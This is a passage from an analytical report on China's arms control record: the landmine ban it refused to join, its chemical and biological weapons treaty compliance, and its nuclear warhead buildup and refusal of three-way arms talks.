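Supporters of a total ban thought the protocol was far too modest. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (Global Rift, 2026) recounts how Canada and its partners deliberately bypassed the United Nations disarmament bodies, which required consensus, and worked closely with campaigners. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Ottawa Convention. China had taken no part in the negotiations.

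| | Amended Protocol II | Ottawa Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | By consensus within the CCW | By a coalition of willing states |
| Use of antipersonnel mines | Allowed within limits | Banned "under any circumstances" |
| Existing stocks | No ceiling | Destruction within four years |
| Existing minefields | Fencing, marking and guarding | Clearance within ten years |
| United States, Russia, India and Pakistan | All members | All outside |

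China says its national defence needs prevent it from joining. It has about 22,000 kilometres of land borders with 14 neighbours and describes its military strategy as defensive. Mines are a cheap way to slow an invading army. According to Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025), China keeps mines around military sites and along some of its borders, and its army once estimated there were about two million on the Vietnamese border alone.

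Large stocks would also have made joining expensive, though nobody outside China knows how large they were. Landmine Monitor long used an estimate of 110 million antipersonnel mines, twice as many as all members of the Ottawa Convention together have destroyed. To meet the convention's four-year deadline, China would have had to destroy 27.5 million a year. In 2014 Chinese officials put the stock at less than five million, which would mean destroying less than 1.25 million a year. They also said that mines were no longer prominent in China's defence doctrine. Joining would therefore have been much easier than outsiders had assumed, but China's position did not change.

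Johnston discusses the refusal as a counterexample to social influence and asks why criticism had so little effect. Ambrosetti finds this discussion illuminating, and thinks the case shows the weakness of negotiations that bypass ordinary diplomacy and rely on noisy public campaigns. Many other states also refused the ban. Egypt and Iran still complain that states negotiated the convention outside the UN. In the United States, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, called the process objectionable and warned that the ban would weaken the defence of South Korea.

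This explanation is plausible, but China's choices on the two treaties cannot confirm it. The Ottawa Convention demanded more of China than the protocol did, and governments whose opinion China valued put less pressure on it to join. A government concerned mainly with what it had to give up would have accepted the protocol and refused the ban, and so would one that mainly feared standing alone. Separating these motives requires a treaty that demanded a lot and would have isolated China if it refused. The nuclear test ban comes closest, and China signed it, which gives Johnston's explanation some support.

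China's refusal to join the ban is clearer evidence against an internalized norm. If Chinese leaders had come to believe that antipersonnel mines were wrong, the choice of forum and whether other states also held out should not have mattered much. The leaders may still have accepted the narrower norm that armies should not use mines indiscriminately. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the protocol's members, praises the protocol for balancing humanitarian concerns with "legitimate military needs".

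### Restraint without membership

China has nevertheless done some of what the Ottawa Convention requires, most notably on exports. Its 1996 moratorium covers only mines that fall short of the protocol's standards, so China could lawfully sell newer mines that meet those standards. Yet Landmine Monitor has recorded no Chinese exports of antipersonnel mines of any type since then. Secret sales are possible, but investigators found recently made Chinese antivehicle mines, which the Ottawa Convention does not cover, in Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2014. They would probably have noticed new antipersonnel mines as well.

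China's destruction of old mines is harder to assess. In 2014 China said it had destroyed "several hundred thousand" over two decades, and in 2016 a Defence Ministry official told Landmine Monitor that it was destroying the remaining mines that could not self-destruct. Destroying several hundred thousand mines cannot account for a fall from 110 million to less than five million. Unless China left most of its destruction unreported, the old estimate of 110 million was far too high.

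China began clearing its border with Vietnam in 1992, before either treaty existed. In 2009 it announced that it had finished clearing the mined areas on its territory, but in 2011 an official acknowledged that it kept a few minefields for defence, and in 2015 the army began another clearance campaign. In 2019 China reported clearing about 58 square kilometres along its borders with Vietnam and Myanmar in three years. It reported destroying 563 mines in 2024, without saying whether they were antipersonnel or antivehicle mines.

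China also helps other countries clear mines. By its own count, it has assisted more than 40 countries since 1998, held nearly 30 international training courses and helped clear tens of thousands of mines. This help is useful but modest compared with the work of Ottawa Convention members, which destroyed at least 105,640 antipersonnel mines while clearing land in 2024 alone, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the ban campaign's yearly report.

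Chinese diplomats observed all but one of the first 18 annual meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's members and all of the first four review conferences, according to the convention's *China* page. China used to abstain on the annual UN General Assembly resolution urging all states to join, but has voted in favour since 2005. In 2024 Russia voted against it, and the 14 states that abstained included the United States, India, Pakistan, Vietnam and both Koreas. In 2021 China told the Security Council that it supported "the ultimate goal of comprehensive landmine ban".

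A defender of the instrumental reading can explain all this by how little it required of China. The market for antipersonnel mines collapsed when most of the world promised not to buy them, and many of the holdouts made their own. Old mines deteriorate, so an army has its own reasons to destroy them. Clearing the Vietnamese border made it safer for Chinese farmers and traders. Aid earns goodwill, and Xi Jinping announced the latest programme, for Africa, at a summit with African leaders. Voting for a resolution commits China to nothing and makes it look better than the United States. China's continued sale of antivehicle mines also fits this account well, since that market survived.

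China's export record is good evidence for the socialization reading. The army gave up a profitable trade in 1996, before any state had signed the Ottawa Convention and more than two years before the protocol took effect. China appears to have forgone sales it could lawfully have made. Its continued sale of antivehicle mines also fits this reading, because the stigma against antipersonnel mines never extended to them. China also built mine policy into its bureaucracy, where an interministerial committee on humanitarian law, chaired by a vice-premier, regularly reviews its position on the convention. On this account, China came to believe that a respectable power does not sell antipersonnel mines, though it may still own them.

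Concern for status explains this combination better than conviction does. China has done most where other governments could see and approve, but it has kept its landmines. A statistical study summarized in the Peace Science Digest suggests that reputational pressure can influence other governments too. Governments were less likely to use mines when more countries had ratified the ban, presumably because using them would do more damage to their reputations. Signing the ban had a significant effect on a state's conduct in a simple model, but the result changed once the researchers allowed for selection effects.

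### The Europeans who left

Membership has not guaranteed lasting restraint either. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa Convention on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. All five border Russia, which has used antipersonnel mines extensively in Ukraine. Before leaving, they had seemed thoroughly socialized, since they attended the convention's meetings, voted for the yearly resolution and condemned Russia's use of mines. As late as October 2024, Finland joined the other Nordic countries in reaffirming its commitment.

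The Baltic armed forces had not all wanted to leave the mine ban. In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces advised against it in an assessment, and their commander said that more modern weapons could do the same job. In December 2024 the Estonian commander told parliament there was currently no need to withdraw. Three months later the Baltic and Polish defence ministers unanimously recommended withdrawal, saying that the threat had grown and their armies needed freedom of choice. FOI's *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a Swedish defence research report on Finland, attributes the reversal to several causes, mainly new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics after the fighting in Ukraine.

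Finland now plans to buy a million mines for €100 million and begin production in 2028, according to Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*. Ukraine, which is still a member of the convention, told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention for the duration of the war, although the convention does not allow this.

Perhaps these governments never believed in the ban and joined while membership required little sacrifice. Finland, for example, joined only in 2012. Or they may have sincerely believed in it but given more weight to the danger of invasion. The withdrawals fit both explanations. Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the convention and criticized the withdrawals, so a growing threat does not affect every member in the same way.

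The European withdrawals make it harder to treat refusal or exit as proof of a particularly Chinese attitude to treaties. Democracies left a humanitarian treaty they had supported for years, so a Chinese exit from a future treaty under similar danger would not show that Chinese officials had been insincere. The Europeans also left openly and gave the six months' notice the convention requires.

China could resume selling mines that meet the protocol's standards without giving notice or breaking any treaty. The stigma that discourages such sales has weakened since November 2024, when the United States announced that it would send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, apparently reversing a 1992 moratorium. If demand for mines revives elsewhere, China's response will reveal more about its motives than its UN votes have.

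## Chemical and biological weapons: one treaty with inspectors, one without

Investigators can search foreign battlefields for new Chinese landmines, but a secret weapons laboratory leaves much less evidence for outsiders to find. China has joined two treaties banning weapons that could be developed in such a laboratory. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) gives inspectors access to factories and some military sites, while the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors. China says it fully complies with both. Comparing its record under the two treaties may help show whether it keeps its promises when no one is watching, which is one of the five tests for telling conviction from calculation.

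### How the chemical treaty checks its members

The CWC took effect in April 1997 and has 193 members. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains that the treaty defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action. Many ordinary industrial chemicals fit that definition, so members may keep them for peaceful purposes and for protection against chemical attack. A chemical's legality therefore depends largely on what its owner intends to do with it.

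The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks whether members comply with the treaty. Each member first declares any chemical weapons it has, any factories that once made them, and any weapons that another state left on its territory. Every year it also declares plants that handle chemicals on the treaty's three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with few uses except as weapons, while the chemicals on Schedules 2 and 3 have wider industrial uses.

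Inspectors then visit declared sites to check that the declarations are accurate. These routine inspections cannot find a laboratory that a government has left off its list, so the treaty also lets any member request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop one only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. China accepted this rule in 1993, before it fought to make inspections under the nuclear test ban harder to approve. But as far as is publicly known, no member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the rule has not yet placed any burden on China.

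### What inspectors have seen in China

China's legislature approved the CWC in 1996, but the government completed ratification only on 25 April 1997, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). The United States ratified the same day, according to the U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024). Both may have wanted to be founding members, since the treaty took effect four days later. The timing also suggests that China waited until its main rival was ready to be bound, as it apparently still does with the test ban.

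In 1997 China declared that it had run a small offensive chemical weapons programme and dismantled it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. Two online reference pages from doc.surf, neither of them a strong source, conflict on the number of former production sites. *China and weapons of mass destruction* gives three, and *Chemical weapon proliferation* gives two. China is not among the eight states that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists as having declared stockpiles. According to the United Nations, treaty members had destroyed or converted all 97 declared production facilities by the end of 2018, which should include China's.

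By March 2025 the OPCW had carried out 710 inspections in China, more than in any other country by the Chinese government's count. China's own figures don't support the Arms Control Association's view that more than 500 inspections have verified that the old programme is gone. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023) counts 621 inspections by April 2023, of which 475 concerned chemical plants and other permitted activities. The ministry separately counts 146 inspections of chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China. Those two figures add up to 621, which leaves no visits to China's former weapons factories unless the ministry counted them elsewhere.

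China has hosted so many inspections mainly because it has the world's largest chemical industry. For 2022 it declared 1,450 plant sites, of which 1,390 were large enough to qualify for inspection, about 28 percent of the world total. Inspectors made 84 visits to these sites between 2018 and April 2023, or about 16 a year. At that rate, they would need almost ninety years to visit every qualifying plant once. The pandemic slowed them down, and unpredictable visits still give plant managers a reason to comply. Even so, the inspections cover a small sample of the sites that China chose to declare.

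The OPCW's access to a Chinese army laboratory that handles nerve agents is more revealing, because the army at first saw arms control as a threat to its secrets. The CWC lets each member keep one small facility for making Schedule 1 chemicals for purposes such as testing gas masks. China's belongs to the Institute of Chemical Defence, part of the army's Academy of Military Sciences, and OPCW staff made a technical visit there in 2019.

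China also wrote the treaty into its own law. It issued regulations on controlled chemicals in 1995, two years before the treaty bound it, which looks like the selection effect. But it kept adding rules after it joined. In 2001 it made the illegal production, transport or storage of toxic substances a crime, and in 2002 it began to control exports of chemical equipment and of chemicals outside the treaty's schedules. It updated the export list in 2022 and merged its lists of dual-use goods in 2024. A committee of 17 government bodies coordinates the work, with offices in the provinces and in some cities and counties.

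All this takes effort, but China had material reasons to do it. The CWC restricts members' trade in the more dangerous chemicals with states outside the treaty, so a country with a large chemical industry would have lost business by staying out.

### American charges and Chinese votes

In 2001 the State Department concluded that China had "an active offensive R&D CW program" and possibly an undeclared stockpile, according to NTI's *China Chemical Overview*. By 2005 the department made the milder claim that China could mobilize its industry to produce chemical weapons. Inspections may have contributed to the change, but routine inspectors would not have seen an undeclared stockpile, and American analysts may have decided that their earlier evidence was weak.

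The United States could have tested its charges by requesting a challenge inspection. It may have had too little evidence to justify one, or feared exposing intelligence sources or provoking a Chinese request to inspect an American laboratory. In November 2024 it told OPCW members that it was concerned about China's interest in toxins and in pharmaceutical-based agents, which are drugs that an army or police force might use to incapacitate people.

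China's votes on chemical attacks elsewhere are harder to reconcile with a strong belief in the norm. In June 2018, China and 23 other members voted against a decision that led the OPCW to set up a team to identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. China later opposed two decisions on Syria's possession and use of chemical weapons, and from 2018 it voted against the OPCW's budget five years in a row because the budget paid for this work.

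China argues that the CWC does not authorize such a team and that investigations should use the treaty's existing procedures. A sincere supporter of the ban could make this legal argument, especially one who thinks powerful states will abuse the findings. But the votes also helped shield Syria and its ally Russia. A government that thought chemical weapons intolerable would probably propose another way to find out who had used them.

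### The weapons Japan left behind

The CWC gives China a claim on Japan that would be hard to get elsewhere. During the Second World War the Japanese army used chemical weapons in China, and in 1945 it buried or dumped what was left. China's State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a defence white paper, counts 1,791 documented uses and more than 200,000 casualties. It says the abandoned weapons have since poisoned more than 2,000 people. The treaty obliges a state that abandoned chemical weapons in another country to destroy them and to supply the money, technology and experts. Japan acknowledged this duty in a 1999 memorandum with China.

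Japan has missed four deadlines for this work, the first in 2007, according to Global Times' *OPCW's visit to China offers an objective view* (2026). Under the plan the Executive Council approved in October 2022, Japan should finish at Haerbaling in Jilin province, the largest burial site, by the end of 2027. The same deadline covers all other items declared by the end of 2022.

| Date | Items recovered or declared | Items destroyed |
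|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | About 56,000 | About 46,000 |
| August 2025 | 163,714 | About 133,659 |
| End of February 2026 | 183,133 | 149,378 |

The 2017 figures come from the OPCW (2017) and the 2025 figures from Japan. The latest figures, from *Statement* by Japan's ambassador, Michii (2026), imply that Japan had destroyed about 82 percent of the items declared so far. The backlog still grew from about 30,000 items to nearly 34,000 in half a year, because crews recovered weapons faster than they destroyed them.

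Many more abandoned Japanese chemical weapons are probably still in the ground. In 2017 the OPCW estimated that 330,000 were buried at Haerbaling alone. If that is right, more than 180,000 remain there, even assuming that every one destroyed so far came from that site. At the recent pace of about 2,600 a month, Japan could not finish destroying them before late 2031.

China uses the treaty's meetings to press Japan to destroy its abandoned chemical weapons faster. In September 2026 the OPCW's director-general and diplomats from a dozen countries toured sites in Jilin at China's invitation. In November the Chinese delegation held an event in The Hague for more than 100 representatives, where it complained that Japan had cut its budget for the work by 22 percent in a year, according to Xinhua's *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026).

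This stake makes it difficult to read China's support for the CWC as conviction. If China left the treaty or openly broke it, it would weaken its strongest legal claim on Japan and lose a forum in which it can embarrass a rival. China's requests to other members also follow its interests closely. In 2023 it wanted the OPCW to protect the budget for verifying the destruction of Japan's weapons. It also wanted no additional burden from industrial inspections, and a more even spread of them across regions, since they would otherwise fall more heavily on China than on any other country.

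Japan's attacks may also have given China a sincere aversion to such weapons. NTI's *China Biological Overview* describes Japan's large-scale germ warfare between 1937 and 1945 as a heavy influence on China's later nonproliferation efforts. But an aversion that came from these attacks would have existed long before Chinese diplomats sat in any international institution, so it would not support the socialization reading either.

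### A ban that runs on voluntary reports

The BWC forbids members to develop or keep germs and toxins in kinds or amounts that have no peaceful justification. Toxins are poisons from living things, and the CWC also covers them. The BWC took effect in 1975, and SIPRI counts 190 members. Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the treaty has no body that can verify compliance. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where China has a veto.

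The UN secretary-general can send experts to investigate, but only when someone may have used biological or chemical weapons. China has nominated experts and laboratories for this mechanism and organized laboratory tests for it in 2022 and 2024. *中俄等18国发表联合声明* (闫, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that China, Russia and 16 other states asked in October 2026 for a review of the mechanism's rules, which have changed little since 1990. An update seems reasonable after 36 years, but a review would also give states that dislike such investigations a chance to restrict them.

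In place of inspections, BWC members agreed in 1987 to exchange information every year. These confidence-building measures are political commitments, and nobody checks whether the information is true. China has reported every year since 1989, which is a better record than many members have. Only a little over 110 members reported in 2024. China's reports cover disease outbreaks, high-security laboratories, defence research, publications and vaccine plants, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2025). Each member decides whether to make its reports public, and the ministry does not say how many of China's are. Outsiders can therefore confirm that China reports regularly, but they have much more trouble judging the reports' contents.

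Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections in the 1990s. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American defence and business secrets, and the talks collapsed. China says it took an active part in the talks and regrets their failure. In 2022 members set up a working group to develop ways of strengthening the treaty, possibly through legally binding measures. China told the group in a paper that a verification mechanism is the most effective way to ensure compliance and build trust, and it called again for a binding protocol in its 2025 white paper. By late 2025 the group had a draft final report, which the UN's disarmament chief described as a solid basis for negotiation, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

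China's support for biological weapons inspections is weak evidence that it has nothing to hide, because until a protocol is likely to pass, supporting one requires little of China and makes the United States look like the obstacle. China also supported a nuclear test ban in principle while bargaining hard over who could order an inspection and on what evidence. Its position on those details in a biological weapons protocol would be better evidence of its intentions than its general support for verification.

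China has had more success with a voluntary code for scientists. It proposed the code at a BWC conference in 2016 and hosted a workshop on a draft in Tianjin in 2018. In July 2021 Chinese and foreign scientists agreed on the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, ten principles on topics including ethics, training, research management and the publication of findings. The InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, endorsed them, and the World Health Organization drew on them in its own guidance.

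Johnston thinks this kind of contact among specialists can persuade people, and here the Chinese side wrote much of the text. The commitment is also easy to make, because the guidelines do not require any government to open a laboratory or stop a project.

### What Washington alleges and what it discloses

The U.S. State Department (2025) makes two complaints in its April compliance report, one of them about the past. It assesses that China ran an offensive biological programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s and made weapons from ricin, botulinum toxins and the germs that cause anthrax, plague, cholera and tularemia. China's yearly reports have never mentioned such a programme, and the department says it cannot tell whether China destroyed what it had.

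The other complaint is about current research. The department says that in 2024 Chinese military medical institutions worked on toxins and biotechnology "with potential BW applications", and that China's yearly reports leave out research on marine toxins. It thinks China can probably use publicly available AI tools to advance such work. Toxin research is a typical dual-use problem because a laboratory developing an antidote has to learn how the poison works and often has to make some.

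The department discloses its conclusions but very little evidence. It names two former production sites, in Beijing and Lingbao, but no current institute, project or document, and notes that it may provide more at a higher level of classification. It is also careless in places. For example, it refers to China "signing the BWC in 1972", but China joined in 1984. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* also criticized the 2020 edition for thin evidence.

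The department's wording still has some value because it varies in strength from country to country. The department says outright that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes and are violating the BWC. It says only that the Chinese research "raises concerns" and that the department lacks enough information about China's old programme. Officials who can see the classified evidence, and who have little reason to be kind to Beijing, have therefore not accused China of a current violation.

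China denies that it ever had a biological weapons programme. Its 2025 white paper says that China "always fully and rigorously fulfills its international obligations", but this general statement does not address the marine toxins or the two sites. The two governments used to discuss the matter privately. In 2020 Chinese officials cited technical problems and did not appear at a video meeting, their first refusal in four years according to The Washington Times (2021). They declined again the following year.

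### Different conduct or different visibility

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | OPCW inspectors | Nobody |
| Declarations | Required by treaty | Political commitment |
| Inspections in China | 710 by March 2025 | None |
| Past Chinese programme | Declared in 1997 | Denied |
| Recent American concern | Toxins and pharmaceutical-based agents | Toxins and other dual-use research by the military |

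If the State Department is right about the history, China kept an offensive biological programme for about three years or more after it joined the BWC, and so failed to comply when no one was checking. Defenders of the socialization reading can reply that China was then new to arms control and could not be expected to have absorbed the rules. But inexperience does not explain why China has stayed silent about the programme in every report since, over decades in which its diplomats and scientists became experienced members of these institutions.

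China's admission about chemical weapons makes its silence about biological weapons more suspicious. It declared a past chemical programme in 1997, when inspectors might have exposed a false declaration. It has never faced biological inspectors and has admitted no biological programme, as the instrumental reading would predict. But the difference may be innocent, because China may never have had a biological programme. Admitting to one would also have been more damaging, because the chemical programme could have ended before China joined the CWC, whereas the biological programme that Washington describes continued after China joined the BWC.

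In China's favour, the 2025 report does not say that China has an offensive biological programme today, whereas in 2005 the State Department judged that China still kept some elements of an offensive capability, in violation of the BWC. The current wording, "at least the late 1980s", leaves open when the programme ended. If China did end the programme, it did so without inspectors forcing it to. That would be unobserved compliance, although late, and only weak evidence of a changed belief. Biological weapons are slow and hard to control, and a government that already had nuclear weapons might have given up biological ones for purely military reasons.

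For the years since then, differences in how much outsiders can see could account for most of the difference between the two records. Suppose, hypothetically, that the Chinese military runs ten suspicious-looking but lawful projects in each field, and that inspectors can visit and clear eight of the chemical ones. Outsiders would be left with two chemical concerns and ten biological ones, although China had behaved identically in both fields. The public record also depends on what the State Department decides to publish. Its 2018 biological section covered only Russia, and in 2019 it brought back the other countries (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2019), although China's conduct is unlikely to have changed that much in a year.

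The chemical record may also look cleaner than it should. Inspectors visit the plants China declares, so a government that wanted to cheat would do it elsewhere. Syria joined the CWC in 2013 and hosted inspectors, but still hid materials and used chemical weapons. Undeclared data centres would create the same problem for AI limits. Under both treaties, the remaining American concerns about China involve military research on toxins and work that routine inspections do not reach.

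The 710 inspections are therefore good evidence that China accepts scrutiny of its declared industry, but much weaker evidence about its military laboratories. Neither record shows that China follows these norms out of conviction. China could provide better evidence without waiting for a new protocol by including its marine toxin research in its yearly reports or inviting foreign experts into a military medical institute, as it did at the Institute of Chemical Defence.

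## The nuclear buildup since 2020 and the refusal of three-way arms control

China has accepted some treaty limits on nuclear tests, landmines, chemical weapons and biological weapons, but it has never accepted a limit on the number of its nuclear warheads. In 2020 the Pentagon estimated China's stockpile in the low 200s. By January 2026 it had grown to about 620, and China had turned down American proposals to negotiate limits together with Russia. This is the hardest case for the socialization reading, because the growth came forty years after China joined the disarmament talks in Geneva.

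### From about 200 warheads to about 620

The Chinese government publishes no count of its warheads, so outsiders have to estimate the number. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, estimates warhead numbers from observations of missiles and bases and from the amount of plutonium and highly enriched uranium each country has probably made.

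| Warheads, January 2026 | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| On missiles or at operational bases | 34 | 1,770 | 1,796 |
| In storage | 586 | 1,930 | 2,604 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | None | 1,342 | 1,020 |
| Total | 620 | 5,042 | 5,420 |

The United States has about eight times as many warheads as China, or six times as many without the retired ones.

The size of China's stockpile before the buildup is uncertain. Wu cites an estimate of 260 warheads for 2015, which is higher than the Pentagon's figure for 2020. If the Pentagon's figure was too low, China has more than doubled its stockpile rather than tripled it. Either way, SIPRI finds that China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country.

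The missile force has grown even more visibly. In 2021 researchers using commercial satellite pictures found three large fields of underground launchers, or silos, under construction in northern China. Wu counts 320 of these silos, which are for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) adds 30 more in the mountains of eastern China, and puts the number of missiles already loaded in the northern fields in the hundreds. Breaking Defense (2025) reported the Pentagon's count as "more than 100". Kristensen and Korda know of no public evidence that these missiles carry nuclear warheads, but they estimate that China now has more ICBM launchers than either the United States or Russia.

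In its latest report, from December 2025, the Pentagon projected that China would have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. It also said production had slowed and the stockpile had stayed in the low 600s through 2024. China had been adding an estimated 100 warheads a year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), but Kristensen and Korda's figures imply that it added about 20 in 2025. China would have to add 76 a year to reach 1,000 by the end of 2030.

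Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, asks how a "massive nuclear expansion" can be consistent with slower production. China may be building silos and missiles faster than warheads to put on them. The Federation of American Scientists considers the projection of 1,000 warheads increasingly plausible.

American forecasts of nuclear growth have been both too low and too high. In 2020 the Pentagon expected China's stockpile to double within a decade, but by its own count the stockpile roughly tripled in four years. That same year the United States predicted a large increase in Russia's non-strategic nuclear weapons, meant for regional or battlefield use, but SIPRI says this has still not happened. Even with 1,000 warheads, China would have only about a quarter as many usable warheads as either the United States or Russia.

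### A condition without a number

Since 1971, China had been telling the two largest nuclear powers to disarm first. In the early 1980s it specified that it would join the talks once the United States and the Soviet Union, which then had more than 50,000 warheads between them, had cut their arsenals by half. Later in the decade the superpowers began to negotiate cuts of about half in their long-range weapons, and by 1988 China was asking for "drastic" cuts, without saying how large.

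China changed its condition just when a government looking for reasons to stay out of negotiations would have done so. But the change was also reasonable, because the superpowers would still have had more than 25,000 warheads after halving their arsenals, while China had a few hundred.

The United States and Russia together have about 10,500 nuclear warheads, roughly four-fifths fewer than in the early 1980s, but China still says they must make further cuts first. China no longer attaches a number to this condition, so only China can decide when the other two have met it.

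### The 2022 review and the talks that stopped

At the NPT review conference in August 2022, China opposed new commitments on nuclear transparency, according to Meier and Staack (2022) in *Engaging China on Multilateral Arms Control*. China also defeated calls for a moratorium on producing fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that warheads need. Fu Cong, who headed the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, argued that American missile defences and the possible deployment of American missiles in Asia threatened China's ability to retaliate. Under those conditions, he said, nobody could expect China to be "both transparent in doctrine and transparent in numbers".

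On the second-to-last day of the conference, China dropped its objection to the wording on transparency so that a final document could go forward. Russia then blocked the document. The conference's president said he had the impression that the two countries had no overall joint strategy. China's concession fits Johnston's account of social influence, since the conference worked by consensus and China would have shared the blame with Russia if it had held out. But China gave way only on wording and not on the moratorium, which could have limited how many warheads it could build.

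Chinese and American officials met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023. China then declined to continue the talks, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. Medeiros found that Chinese officials had also tied some of their export pledges to the state of relations with Washington. A government that thought nuclear talks made both countries safer would have given up some of its own security by stopping them. But the United States also broke off its nuclear dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine.

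In its November 2025 white paper, the Chinese government reaffirmed its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Its declared aim is still to keep only the minimum force that national security requires. Since the government does not say how large that force is, it can raise the minimum whenever American defences improve.

### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its main limits while the two countries negotiated a successor. Trump did not accept, and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a "new era" of arms control that included China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

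China now had a stronger argument for staying out of three-way arms control, because the United States and Russia, which it had told to disarm first, were no longer under any limit. Its bargaining position also improved, because Washington had now said in public that a new agreement needed China. According to Kastner, Pearson and Rector's theory, being needed in this way lets a rising power hold out for better terms.

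At a summit with Xi on 24 September 2026, Trump asked again for three-way negotiations, according to the White House. The Chinese account of the meeting did not mention the request. The Arms Control Association's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026) notes that Beijing has repeatedly rejected the idea since Trump first raised it in 2019, and has instead proposed that the nuclear powers promise one another not to use nuclear weapons first. Such an agreement would require little change from China, which already has this policy, and much more from the United States, which keeps open the option of using nuclear weapons first to defend its allies.

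On 16 October, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China's nuclear forces were not remotely on the same level as those of the United States and Russia. According to 孟 (2026), in *特朗普称美正就无核化问题与中俄磋商，中方回应*, she said that asking China to join disarmament talks "at this stage" was unfair, unreasonable and impossible. 东方财富网's *特朗普称美国正与俄罗斯、中国就无核化进行对话 外交部回应* (2026) has "not feasible" instead of "impossible", which is a little softer.

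Her argument about the gap is true for warheads, though it gets weaker as China builds. The American total is now eight times the Chinese one, and it would be five times if China had 1,000. The argument is not true for ICBM launchers, of which China has the most, or for hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can change course in flight. Meier and Staack write that China is ahead of the United States in hypersonic weapons and is therefore unlikely to discuss even transparency about them. So China avoids talks about weapons in which it leads as well as those in which it lags, as one would expect from a government concerned with relative gains.

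A fair three-way treaty would be difficult to design even if all three governments wanted one. New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. The same ceiling would not restrict China for years, and the United States would be agreeing to a large Chinese increase. If each country had to stay near its present level, the treaty would make China's inferiority permanent. Wu says the test ban did this to China's warhead designs.

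### What changed at Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026, Xi hosted Trump and Putin in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three countries. They announced "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons" and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Xi said that nuclear weapons should eventually be banned and destroyed, but did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first.

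Trump had told Fox News that morning that the Chinese say they will stop building nuclear weapons if the United States gives up 2,000 of its own. That would be 54 percent of the usable American stockpile, close to what China asked for in the early 1980s. It would leave the United States with 1,700 warheads, almost three times as many as China has. Trump is the only source for this account, and he may have been describing a debating point rather than an offer.

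Xi's omission is weak evidence of a new policy. Mao Ning had restated the refusal only five weeks earlier, and Xi, as host, had reasons to leave a complaint out of his welcoming remarks. The joint statement contained no steps toward limits. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called it "woefully insufficient". He pointed out that the five recognized nuclear powers had promised more in 2022 and have held a formal dialogue since 2010 with no tangible results on disarmament.

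Wu divides arms control into limits on weapons and measures that make war by accident or misjudgment less likely, such as giving notice of missile launches. He wrote in 2025 that limits were unrealistic for the time being, and that China had persistently avoided risk-reduction measures too. He thought Chinese strategists would probably not see a shared interest in reducing risks until they believed that China's forces could survive a first strike. China agreed to discuss nuclear risks after it had loaded many of its new silos, so his explanation may be right. But Xi may have mainly valued the setting, where he received the other two presidents as equals and described the three countries as "the main victors of World War II".

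### What Johnston expected in 1996

In *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization* (1996), Johnston wrote that China already had the technical capacity to make its nuclear force two to three times as large. Whether it did so would depend on four things: money and technology, Chinese thinking about nuclear doctrine, China's commitment to nuclear arms control agreements, and American decisions about weapons and arms control. He thought the first three were more or less fixed and all pointed to further modernization. The fourth was the easiest for other governments to change.

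Johnston used a rough figure of 300 strategic warheads and warned that the margin of error was very large. Two to three times that figure is 600 to 900, a range China entered about thirty years later. His forecast of capacity was therefore sound, but China left most of that capacity unused for more than two decades.

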